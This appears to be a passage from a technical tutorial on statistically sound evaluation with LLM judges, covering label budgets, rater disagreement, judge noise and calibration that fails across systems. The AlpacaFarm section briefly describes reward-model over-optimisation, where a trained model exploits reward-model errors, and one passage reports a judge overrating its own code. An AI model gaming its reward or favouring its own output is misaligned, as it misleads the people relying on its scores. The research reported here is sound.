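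*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a simple check on how a budget is split between judge verdicts and oracle labels. The split is best when the share of the budget spent on labels equals the share of the variance that comes from calibration. With 2,000 verdicts at one cent each and 200 labels at $1 each, labels take 91% of the budget and calibration accounts for 94% of the variance, so the split is close to the best. In the paper's own experiment, GPT-5 served as the oracle and labelled 5% of the items, fewer than the rule recommends. The experiment still ranked systems with 94% accuracy, at a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label every item.

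### Small and non-random slices in simulations

With few labels, the formula for savings is too optimistic because the evaluator also has to estimate the weight on the judge. Arawjo warns that with 15 to 50 labels, ordinary PPI++ can do worse than the human labels alone. Park, Zecchin and Simeone, in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, address this problem with a method that relies less on an inaccurate judge and falls back on human labels if necessary.

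Arawjo simulated slices of 15, 30 and 80 labels using the evalstats package, which stabilises the weight. When the slice was random, a corrected paired t-test using the judge detected a modest true difference between two systems 48% of the time, compared with 23% for the human labels alone. In a separate set of simulations with 1,000 judged items, a ρ² of 0.4 made each label worth about 1.57 labels on average, slightly less than the formula predicts. At a ρ² of 0.2, the worst case was 1.06. Arawjo therefore recommends at least 30 labels for each system and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. For pass-or-fail verdicts, ρ² values of 0.4 and 0.2 correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.6 and 0.43.

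Arawjo took 860 essays by English learners on four topics, to which trained raters had given about the same scores on average. A panel of six model judges found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002). Arawjo then corrected the panel's scores with 30 random human labels per topic, and repeated this with 300 different sets of labels. The corrected analysis found a difference in only 3.7% of the repeats, the same rate as an analysis of the human labels alone. With a ρ² of 0.42, combining the 30 labels with the panel's scores was about as informative as having 47 human labels alone.

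Choosing items non-randomly for human labelling caused bigger problems than labelling only a small slice. Arawjo made the chance of a label depend on the item, as it does when people check only borderline cases, and didn't account for this in the analysis. The nine tests should give false positives 5% of the time. Their average rates still looked acceptable, at 4.7% to 6.3%, but the highest rate in any scenario was 18% for the Wilcoxon test, 22% for the paired t-test and 59% for the Friedman test. Tests that compare two systems on the same items were generally the most robust, probably because a badly chosen slice distorts both systems' scores in similar ways.

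Comparing the judge's pass rate in the slice with its pass rate elsewhere can reveal a badly chosen slice. In the example with long answers, the rates were 80% and 64.4%, a gap of more than four standard errors. A small gap is weaker evidence that the slice was well chosen, because the labelled answers may still differ from the rest in ways that don't affect the judge's verdicts.

### Choosing items to measure the judge's reliability

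Unell and colleagues designed Metric Match for cases where the aim is to estimate how well the judge agrees with people, not to correct a score. Several other models first score every item, and the judge's agreement with them is measured on the full set. The method then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the labelling budget allows, and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the full-set figure. People label only this subset, and their agreement with the judge on it is the estimate.

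Unell and colleagues tested five judges on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels. Compared with random subsets, Metric Match lowered the average error by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. Its average error was lower in 84% of the comparisons, but it came closer to the truth in only 54% of individual trials, so an evaluator who uses it once is only slightly more likely than not to benefit. The advantage was largest with five or ten labels and had mostly disappeared by 50.

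Metric Match trades an unbiased estimate for one with a smaller typical error. It assumes that if models agree with one another to a typical degree on a subset, they also agree with people to a typical degree on it. This assumption failed on some datasets, where random selection did better. The chosen subset is also not a simple random sample, so an evaluator who wants a PPI++ interval for a pass rate should draw a separate random sample.

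### From interval width to slice size

An evaluator who wants a pass rate to within a given margin can choose the size of a random slice as follows:

1. Choose the margin w, such as 0.05 for ± 5 points.
2. Guess the human pass rate t and calculate V = t(1 − t). If there is no good guess, use 0.25, the largest possible value.
3. Take ρ² from an earlier test of the judge on similar answers, or from a random pilot.
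4. With M judged answers, including the slice, calculate the number of labels:

n = V(1 − ρ²) / ( (w/1.96)² − Vρ²/M )

5. Draw n answers at random, including any from the pilot, and recalculate the interval once people have labelled them.

For the running example this gives:

| Margin | Human labels alone | With 2,000 judged answers | With unlimited judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 10 points | 93 | 58 | 57 |
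| ± 5 points | 369 | 245 | 227 |
| ± 3 points | 1,025 | 785 | 630 |

A margin of ± 2 points is impossible with 2,000 answers, because the formula requires more labels than there are answers. The evaluator would have to generate and judge more answers.

The least certain input is usually ρ². If a pilot of 30 labels gives 0.385, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65, so it is safer to plan with a low figure. With a ρ² of 0.2, a margin of ±5 points takes 307 labels instead of 245. Comparing two chatbots takes even more labels. If their slices are independent, each chatbot needs about twice as many labels for the difference between their scores to have the same margin as a single score.

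## Putting disagreement among raters into the error bars

The corrections so far treated the human labels as correct. But people disagree about the same answers, and five other raters might well have accepted 54% or 66% of the chatbot's 200 answers instead of 60%. The earlier intervals account for the uncertainty from sampling answers, but not from the choice of raters.

### Three kinds of disagreement

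Some disagreement comes from careless errors, which a rater would correct on a second look. Some comes from a rater's consistent tendency, such as being stricter than others about everything. The rest comes from differences in taste. One rater may prefer brief answers and another detailed ones, so they accept different answers even if they accept the same number.

Evaluators can measure how careless each rater is by asking them to label some answers twice, and how lenient each rater is by comparing how many answers they accept. If carelessness and leniency don't explain why two raters disagree about particular answers, their tastes differ.

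How disagreement among raters affects the result depends on the quantity being estimated. The table applies when each answer has one label and the raters are a random sample of the people whose views matter.

| Source of disagreement | Average share that people accept | Share that most people accept | Share that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Biases the estimate towards 50% | Biases the estimate | Biases the estimate towards 50% |
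| Stable leaning | Widens the interval | Biases the estimate and widens the interval | Widens the interval, and biases the estimate if raters are too strict or too lenient on average |
| Difference of taste | Widens the interval | Biases the estimate and widens the interval | Widens the interval, and biases the estimate if tastes favour wrong answers or count against right ones |

Careless errors on a numerical scale often cancel out, because some scores are too high and others too low. In a pass rate, they cancel only when the true rate is near 50%. If raters accidentally reverse 5% of their verdicts, a chatbot whose answers people would accept 60% of the time scores 59%, but one whose answers they would accept 95% of the time scores 90.5%, because there are many more acceptances than rejections to reverse.

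The average verdict can also differ greatly from the majority verdict. If 60% of people would accept each answer, collecting one label per answer will give a pass rate of about 60%, even though a majority would accept every answer. Estimating the majority verdict therefore requires several labels per answer, which also help correct careless errors by individual raters.

### The variance of a human pass rate

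Suppose five raters divide the 200 answers at random and label 40 each. Their personal acceptance rates, meaning the rates they would reach if they labelled a very large number of answers, have a standard deviation of 10 points. With R raters and n labels, one per answer, the variance of the human pass rate is

σᵣ²/R + σₑ²/n

where σᵣ² is the variance between the raters' personal rates and σₑ² is the variance that remains. A single label has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The raters' leanings account for 0.10² = 0.01 of this, which leaves 0.23. The variance of the pass rate is then 0.01/5 + 0.23/200, or 0.00315, and the 95% interval is 60% ± 11.0 points instead of ± 6.8.

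Labelling more answers shrinks only the second term. If the same five raters labelled a million answers, the interval would still be ± 8.8 points. Even a perfect judge could not get it below that, because a judge can predict which answers people will accept but not whether these five raters are stricter than most people. With the 1,800 extra verdicts, PPI++ gives ± 5.5 points if it ignores the raters' leanings and about ± 10.2 if it includes them. An evaluator who wants ± 5 points needs at least 16 raters, however many labels each one provides.

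The rater term is needed only if the result is meant to apply to people other than the raters. If the raters are five named experts who will decide whether a company buys the chatbot, their leanings are part of what is being measured, and the interval is back to about ± 7.

In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the standard deviation of 10 points, and five raters are too few to do this well. Even if each rater's acceptance rate were known exactly, an observed standard deviation of 10 points would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 6 to 29. A simple remedy is to treat each rater's acceptance rate as a single observation. The evaluator takes the standard deviation of the five rates, divides it by √5 and multiplies by 2.78 instead of 1.96. The larger multiplier comes from Student's t distribution, which allows for a variance estimated from few observations. The table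 shows typical results for 200 labels.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Interval if the raters' variance is known | Interval if it is estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | ± 11.0 | ± 15.6 |
| 10 | 20 | ± 9.1 | ± 10.5 |
| 20 | 10 | ± 8.0 | ± 8.5 |
| 40 | 5 | ± 7.3 | ± 7.6 |
| 200 | 1 | ± 6.8 | ± 6.8 |

The usual formula, which ignores raters, is correct in the last row, where every label comes from a different person.

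### When several raters label the same answers

If raters label the same answers, the labels have two kinds of dependence. Labels on one answer resemble each other because the answer is good or bad, and labels from one rater resemble each other because the rater is strict or lenient. A model with crossed random effects includes both. It treats each label as an overall average plus an effect of the answer, an effect of the rater and a remainder, which contains differences of taste and careless errors. With N answers, R raters and L labels in all, spread evenly, the variance of the average is

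σₐ²/N + σᵣ²/R + σₑ²/L

where σₐ² is the variance between answers. With one label per answer, N equals L and the first and last terms merge, which gives the earlier formula.

Suppose the total variance of 0.24 consists of 0.12 for answers, 0.01 for raters and 0.11 for the remainder. If each of the five raters labels all 200 answers, the evaluator pays for 1,000 labels instead of 200, but the interval only narrows from ± 11.0 to ± 10.2 points. If 25 raters provide the 1,000 labels on the same 200 answers, the interval is ± 6.5 points. If the 25 raters instead label 1,000 different answers, with one label per answer, it is ± 4.9 points.

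Raters' leanings matter less in a comparison of two chatbots if the same raters label answers from both, because a strict rater lowers both scores by about the same amount. With five shared raters and 200 answers from each chatbot, the interval for the difference is ± 9.4 points, compared with ± 15.6 if each chatbot has its own five raters. This assumes that no rater has a particular liking for one of the chatbots.

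The study of such variance components is called generalizability theory and comes from educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying it to model judges, separates the components that change the order of the responses from those that shift all scores up or down. An evaluator who only needs a ranking can ignore the shifts, but the error bars on a published pass rate have to include them.

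*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compared human and AI essay raters by their generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in the averaged scores that reflects real differences between writers. With two tasks and two raters, the coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI raters.

### Resampling by rater

Evaluators can also estimate the interval with a bootstrap instead of a formula. A program draws many new samples from the data, with repeats allowed within each sample, and recalculates the result for each one. The spread of these results gives the interval. If the program draws only answers, the interval leaves out the variation that comes from raters' individual leanings, so it has to draw raters as well and keep all of each chosen rater's labels together.

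In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used real ratings to simulate two AI systems. One answered like the human raters, and they made the other worse by changing 30% of its responses at random. They then checked how many ratings a significance test needed to tell the two apart.

One comparison of two kinds of bootstrap used DICES-350, in which each of 123 people rated all 350 conversations. The first kind drew new raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings. The second kept each person's ratings together. At 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 with the first and 0.045 with the second. When only 20% of the responses were changed, the difference was significant at 25,000 ratings with the first, but not even at 50,000 with the second.

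The gap was larger on a set of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters for every comment in a batch. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

With very few raters, the bootstrap interval is also too narrow, because redrawing from the same few people can't show how different another rater would be. For the five raters in the example, the interval would typically be about ± 9.8 points, compared with ± 11.0 from the formula and ± 15.6 from the t distribution.

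### Dividing a budget between raters and answers

Recent studies give conflicting advice about how many people should label each item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons between models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, also favoured more ratings per item. According to the later paper on rater modelling, they found that a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer was often enough if each item had more than ten.

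Other work favours spreading labels over many items rather than concentrating them on a few. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that this worked better at all 15 budgets it simulated. On three datasets, the first additional label on an item improved predictions of the other raters' labels about two and a half to three times as much as the second. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowdworkers checked explanations of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. Two raters per input were best for most budgets, but one was best when a model supplied an initial estimate.

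Much of the conflict comes from the studies' different aims. Studies that favour many ratings per item usually test how well a system reproduces the spread of human opinion on each item, and a single label shows almost nothing about that spread. On the toxicity data, the rater-modelling paper found that one rating per comment was best for accuracy, which uses only the most common label. Twenty ratings per comment were best for a measure that compares the full spread of ratings, once the analysis took batches into account. For an average pass rate, one label per answer is best as long as there are enough answers to label. Extra labels on the same answers help mainly when new answers are expensive or when the evaluator needs to measure disagreement.

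More raters help in either case, but each one also costs something to recruit and train. With one label per answer, the best number of labels per rater is

√( (σₑ²/σᵣ²) × (cost of a rater / cost of a label) )

If training a rater costs as much as five labels, this gives √(23 × 5), or about 11 labels per rater. The budget for five raters and 200 labels would then cover 14 raters and 155 labels, which narrows the interval from ± 11.0 to ± 9.2 points despite fewer labels.

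### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

An evaluator can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust the scores for it. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) does this for a public OpenAI dataset in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. It uses the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the odds of a higher score from the quality of the summary, the difficulty of the criterion and the strictness of the rater. The model also estimates how each rater uses the scale, because some avoid the top and bottom scores.

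Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. In the raw averages, a model called T5 had the highest-rated summaries of any trained system. After the adjustment, two systems trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the adjustment model to each system separately because they could not estimate a joint version, so the adjusted scores may not be fully comparable between systems, and the new order may not be right. It is safer to conclude that the ranking depends on how the analysis treats raters.

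This kind of adjustment needs overlap in the answers that raters label. If two groups of raters label different sets of answers, a low average from one group could mean strict raters or bad answers. Assigning answers to raters at random also helps, because it makes their sets comparable on average. But no adjustment can establish whether the raters as a whole are stricter than other people, so the σᵣ²/R term remains in any interval meant to cover those other people.

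### People and judges in one model

The same approach can include model judges. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a single statistical model that evaluates the AI systems and their graders together. It places each answer on a continuous hidden scale, which cut-off points divide into the scores that graders actually give. In the version for several graders, the position on this scale is

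baseline + grader's leaning + effect of the system that wrote the answer

In the statistical model, each person's tendency to score high or low comes from a distribution for people, and each AI judge's tendency comes from a distribution for judges. The difference between the two distributions' averages estimates how much more generous or strict judges are than people in general. The uncertainty in that estimate includes the variation within each group, so one unusually strict person isn't mistaken for a difference between people and AI judges. The statistical model also pulls each grader's estimate towards their group's average, which helps when a grader has scored only a few answers.

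Further terms can represent a grader's reaction to particular questions or a judge's preference for a particular system. In one example, Krippendorff's alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. Alpha rose substantially when the researchers removed each grader's tendency to score high or low from the statistical model's predictions. The graders had mostly agreed about which answers were better, but people had given higher scores than the judges.

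All of the paper's examples use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method without showing how real judges behave. One example has only three people and three judges. Groups that small provide little information about how much people or judges vary, so the result depends considerably on the analyst's modeling assumptions.

### The judge's own noise

A model judge may also give different verdicts on the same answer, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this with two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. For each of 29 questions, each judge compared two answers 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10.

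On average, the judge's verdict differed from its most common verdict in 13.6% of the comparisons. The order of the answers also varied between trials, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for one position. Setting the temperature (which controls randomness) to zero cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. How the provider runs the models may explain the rest.

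Differences between repeated scores for the same answer made up 44.7% of the variance in individual scores. That share is high partly because Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The noise in repeated scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the quality of the answers had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up only 8% of the variance.

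Noise of 0.6 points matters for a single answer but shrinks to about 0.013 points in an average over 2,000 answers. The choice of judge is a much bigger problem for an average, because the same judge's bias affects every score.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated these components for the AILuminate safety benchmark. Three judges rated 141 responses several times with different prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Run-to-run noise accounted for less than 0.5%. Messing projected that three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and repeating every call eight times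 would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Messing also tested intervals on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using three judges and five prompts. The intervals were meant to contain the average result over all 15 judge-prompt combinations. With 2,000 comparisons, a 95% interval based on one combination contained that average only 78% of the time. Coverage was better with 100 comparisons, because the interval was wide enough to cover the difference between one combination and the rest.

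These intervals cover the choice of judge and prompt, but not a bias that all the judges share. An evaluator needs them less when correcting one judge with human labels on a random sample of answers. The correction removes that judge's average bias, and the PPI++ interval already reflects run-to-run noise, because noisier verdicts correlate less with the human labels and so widen the interval. This only requires running the judge with the same prompt and settings on the sample as on the other answers.

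### Measurement-system analysis

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they check parts with gauges. In a typical study, several inspectors measure the same parts more than once. The variation between one inspector's repeated measurements is called repeatability, and the variation between inspectors is called reproducibility. If these are large compared with the real differences between parts, the factory needs a better way to measure them.

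Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, apply this idea to panels of model judges. Answers take the place of parts and judges take the place of inspectors. The researchers also change the conditions, for example by swapping the order of two answers or making the rubric stricter. They then model each judge's log-odds of preferring answer A as

a × q + b + d + k + noise

Here q is the panel's underlying preference on that item, a is how strongly the judge follows it, and b is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The term d is the effect of the changed conditions on all judges, and k is any further effect on this judge.

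The method aims to find individual panel verdicts that may be wrong, without using human labels. It gives an item a high risk score if the panel has no clear preference, if a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, or if the verdict changes with the conditions. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, the panel's majority verdict was wrong 34.3% of the time. In the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong 19.5% of the time, compared with 22.2% to 25.2% in the halves chosen by four simpler methods. On MMLU questions, the error rate fell from 23.0% to 6.2%.

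An evaluator could use the scores to send risky items to people. However, q is only what the judges collectively prefer, so an item can still look safe when they all make the same error on it, as Ba and colleagues acknowledge.

### Label noise and training in AlpacaFarm

Disagreement among raters can also change what a model learns from their labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found evidence of this in *AlpacaFarm*, where they built simulated raters so that developers could cheaply test methods for training on human feedback before paying for human labels.

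Many of these methods rely on a reward model. Because the model is imperfect, optimising for its scores can reach a point where the reward keeps rising but people like the answers less, which is called over-optimisation.

Dubois and colleagues first tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the simulated rater. It agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but its labels varied much less. The researchers measured variability as the rate at which a further label differed from the majority of three earlier ones, which was 0.35 for people and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt.

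They then built a pool of 13 simulated raters from different models and prompts to imitate differences between people. They also reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate a person's inconsistency. Together, these changes raised the variability to 0.43, somewhat above the human level.

The researchers started from a version of the open-weight model LLaMA 7B and compared three ways of using the reward model: PPO, a reinforcement learning method; best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward; and expert iteration, which trains the model on answers chosen that way. They increased the optimisation step by step and measured the win rate against an older OpenAI model. Either people or simulated raters supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

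With human raters, the win rate rose and then fell as the reward increased. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, and its results suggested that developers could keep optimising for much longer than they could. The GPT-4 prompt also rated choosing the best of 1,024 answers much higher than PPO, whereas with human raters the win rates were 55% for PPO and 51% for best-of-1,024.

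This probably happens because noisy labels make the reward model less accurate, giving the language model more errors to exploit. In further tests, over-optimisation was strongest when the 13 raters and the reversed labels were combined, and it also seemed to appear with reversed labels alone. Random inconsistency may therefore be enough to cause over-optimisation, even if all raters have the same taste. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a simulator with only this kind of noise, which drew random choices based on the scores of a single reward model.

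A realistic simulation of human raters is not necessarily a good source of training labels. When people judged the answers, a model trained on the consistent labels from the single GPT-4 prompt had a win rate of 50%, compared with 43% for one trained on the noisy pool's labels and 44% for the model before this training. The noisy labels still better predicted what happens when developers train on human feedback. Training on real human labels may therefore start to make answers worse sooner than an experiment would suggest if it uses one consistent model as its oracle, as Liu and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b.

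## When a calibration stops holding

A correction estimated on one chatbot's answers can fail on another's, because a judge's error rates depend on the answers it is judging. In the running example, the judge accepts 90% of the answers that people accept and rejects 70% of those that people reject. Suppose a second chatbot writes more polished answers. People accept 60% of these too, but the polish hides mistakes from the judge, so its sensitivity rises to 0.95 and its specificity falls to 0.5. The judge then accepts 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 77%, of the answers. With the first chatbot's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a corrected score of (0.77 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6, or 78%. This is 18 points too high, slightly worse than the raw score, which was 17 points too high.

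Shared calibration means using one system's correction for another. It is tempting because each new system would otherwise need its own human labels.

### What has to stay the same

The simulation by Lee and colleagues showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the share of good answers changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. They consider this condition realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for calibration and test answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation*, by Landesberg and Narayan, confirmed the result on 9,999 Arena comparisons. When they varied the share of wins in the calibration set from 30% to 70% and kept the test set at about 51%, the average bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.7 points. Their own method, which estimates the expected label at each judge score, was off by 14 points at both extremes.

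Error rates can differ even when the judge and prompt stay the same. Lee and colleagues concede that length and style may also affect verdicts, and suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. The evaluator would correct each group's results and then combine them. This works only for features the evaluator measures, and it leaves fewer labels for each group. If the 80 rejected answers in the running example split evenly into short and long ones, each group's specificity would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

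James Fiedler works out the cost of a mismatch in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If people accept a share t of system A's answers, and the evaluator corrects A's score with error rates from system B, the bias is

[ t × (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity) − (1 − t) × (A's specificity − B's specificity) ] / J

where J is Youden's J for system B. For the polished chatbot this is (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2)/0.6, which gives the 18 points. The division by J enlarges any mismatch, just as it enlarges sampling noise. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help, because with another system's labels its weight has to be 1/J, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

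### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without its final answer, and decided whether it led to the right option. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing system and Gemma a new one with no labelling budget. The table shows the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge.

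| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Some of the rejections may be reasonable, because a model can pick the right option after poor reasoning, but they are errors if the goal is to estimate the share of right answers. The judge's specificity was low for both models, so J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates gave an accuracy of 24%, when the true figure was 77%.

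Applying the same correction to both systems can't fix a ranking that the uncorrected judge got wrong. The estimated difference between them becomes the raw difference divided by J, here −12.7/0.38, or about −33 points. As long as J is positive, the order stays the same and the gap grows.

PPI++ with separate labels for each model picked the right winner, but its estimate of the difference was three times too large and its interval missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels gave an estimate of +14.2 points, with an interval that missed by more. An unlucky split of the questions probably explains much of the error. PPI++ gives a judge with such a low J almost no weight, so the result depends mainly on which questions were in the calibration set, and all of the biology estimates used the same set. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar PPI++ estimates, but these add little independent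 evidence because they relied on the same questions.

### What the difference in J misses

To check whether systems can share a calibration, Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In biology the difference was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, which is clear evidence against shared calibration. In simulations where the true lead was 5 points and one system's J was 0.3, a difference of 0.3 in J made the shared correction less accurate than the raw scores.

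An interval that includes zero is much weaker evidence. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither estimate's interval included the true difference.

The check can also miss a change in leniency. If a judge's sensitivity rises by five points on a new system and its specificity falls by five, J stays the same, but with a J of 0.6 the shared correction overrates the system by 5/0.6, or 8.3 points. A similar change occurred with Mistral Large on the engineering questions. Its specificity was 0.80 for Qwen and 0.64 for Gemma, while its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 20.8 points ahead when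 the true lead was 1.2. The interval for the difference in specificity alone, from −0.25 to −0.07, excluded zero. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer than comparing only their sum.

Both checks require trusted labels for the new system's answers. An evaluator who has those labels can use PPI++ for that system directly, so a check saves labels only if later evaluations of the same systems reuse the calibration.

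### A judge validated on older stories

A judge that did well on older systems can also fail on newer ones. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes such a case in fiction writing. The study tested whether models trained to reason at length before they answer write better short stories. It used 20 story premises to compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training, and to compare GPT-5, at two reasoning settings, with GPT-4o. This produced 60 pairs of stories.

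Seven English and psychology undergraduates read every pair without knowing which model had written which story. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The judge gave each story a score from 1 to 5 on each quality, and the story with the higher average won.

The researchers had checked this judge against human ratings of 97 older stories, written by Reddit users and models from 2023. They used a fifth of the stories as a pool of examples for the prompts, tested several models and prompts on the rest, and picked the best combination for each quality. The resulting judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.644 on average. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same stories to choose the combinations and to test them.

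| Pair | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. If four of the seven readers had preferred GPT-5 in every pair, it would have received 57% of the votes, and a judge that always followed the majority would have chosen it 100% of the time. The GPT-5 rows alone are therefore weak evidence of bias. The DeepSeek row is stronger evidence, because readers leaned towards V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. On overall preference, the judge agreed with people in only 30% of the DeepSeek comparisons.

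The readers also disagreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070, and two readers made the same choice 53.9% of the time, barely more than chance. All three intervals for their overall preferences included 50%, so the study doesn't establish which models people prefer. The researchers attribute the disagreement mainly to taste. Most readers' overall choices followed at least one of the five qualities fairly closely, which would be unlikely if they had clicked at random. But different readers weighted different qualities.

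The older stories varied much more in quality, which made them easier to judge accurately. Suppose the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.644. If the spread in quality shrank to a third and the errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.27. But random errors alone wouldn't make the judge favour one side in 59 of 60 pairs, so it must also have responded to something the reasoning models' stories had in common.

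Sentence length may be part of the explanation. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. Readers also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences. But the DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length, so the judge's preference for R1 must come from something else. A preference for familiar text is an unlikely cause, since the reasoning models' stories were less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge.

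New human labels could correct the judge's win rate here. But a judge that picks the same side nearly every time has a J close to zero, so its verdicts would add almost no information beyond those labels.

### Checking each new system

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing a calibration on every new system before relying on it. They first convert judge scores into expected oracle labels using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the judge's score rises. Suppose answers with judge scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 have average oracle labels of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, with equally many answers at each score. Because the average label falls between 60 and 70, the method merges those two groups and gives both 0.55, which leaves the overall average unchanged. A second version accounts for answer length before fitting the curve, in case the judge rewards length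 for its own sake.

The test then uses about 50 to 200 oracle labels on the new system's answers. For each answer, the evaluator subtracts the calibrated score from the oracle label to get a residual. If the residuals average roughly zero, the evaluator can keep the calibration; otherwise, they have to recalibrate or refuse to report a score.

Landesberg and Narayan calibrated GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap judge, on answers by Llama 3.3 70B to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. They then tested whether the calibration held for four other systems: the same Llama model run again, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give confusing, low-quality answers. The first three passed. The fourth failed because the calibrated judge overrated it by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its place in the ranking was still right.

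The raw judge's 95% intervals contained the oracle's average in none of 50 repeated runs. Intervals that used the calibration curve but treated it as exact contained that average 15% to 52% of the time. This rose to about 95% only when the researchers refitted the curve on each bootstrap sample and corrected the result with the labelled answers' residuals. These figures exclude the unhelpful system, so they describe how well the intervals work when the calibration holds.

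The oracle in this experiment was GPT-5, so the results don't show that the calibrated scores agree with human scores. If GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 nano share a bias, the residuals can average zero while both are wrong. In a smaller experiment that used unit tests on code as the oracle, GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points after calibration. The researchers attribute this to self-preference, though a model may also overlook the mistakes it made when writing the code.

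Passing the test is limited evidence that a calibration still holds. If the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones, for example, the residuals can cancel out, and the calibration will then fail when the proportion of long answers changes. The test also misses moderate errors when the sample is small. With the pass-or-fail judge from the running example, a six-point error would produce a significant result only about a third of the time with 100 labels and 60% with 200.

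When a system fails the test, Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate, because the alternative they mention, adding the average residual to the score, corrects only the average. That is enough for a pass rate, which is itself an average. Adding the average residual from a random sample is plain PPI with calibrated scores, so the labels collected for the test can also provide the correction, as long as the interval accounts for the small sample.

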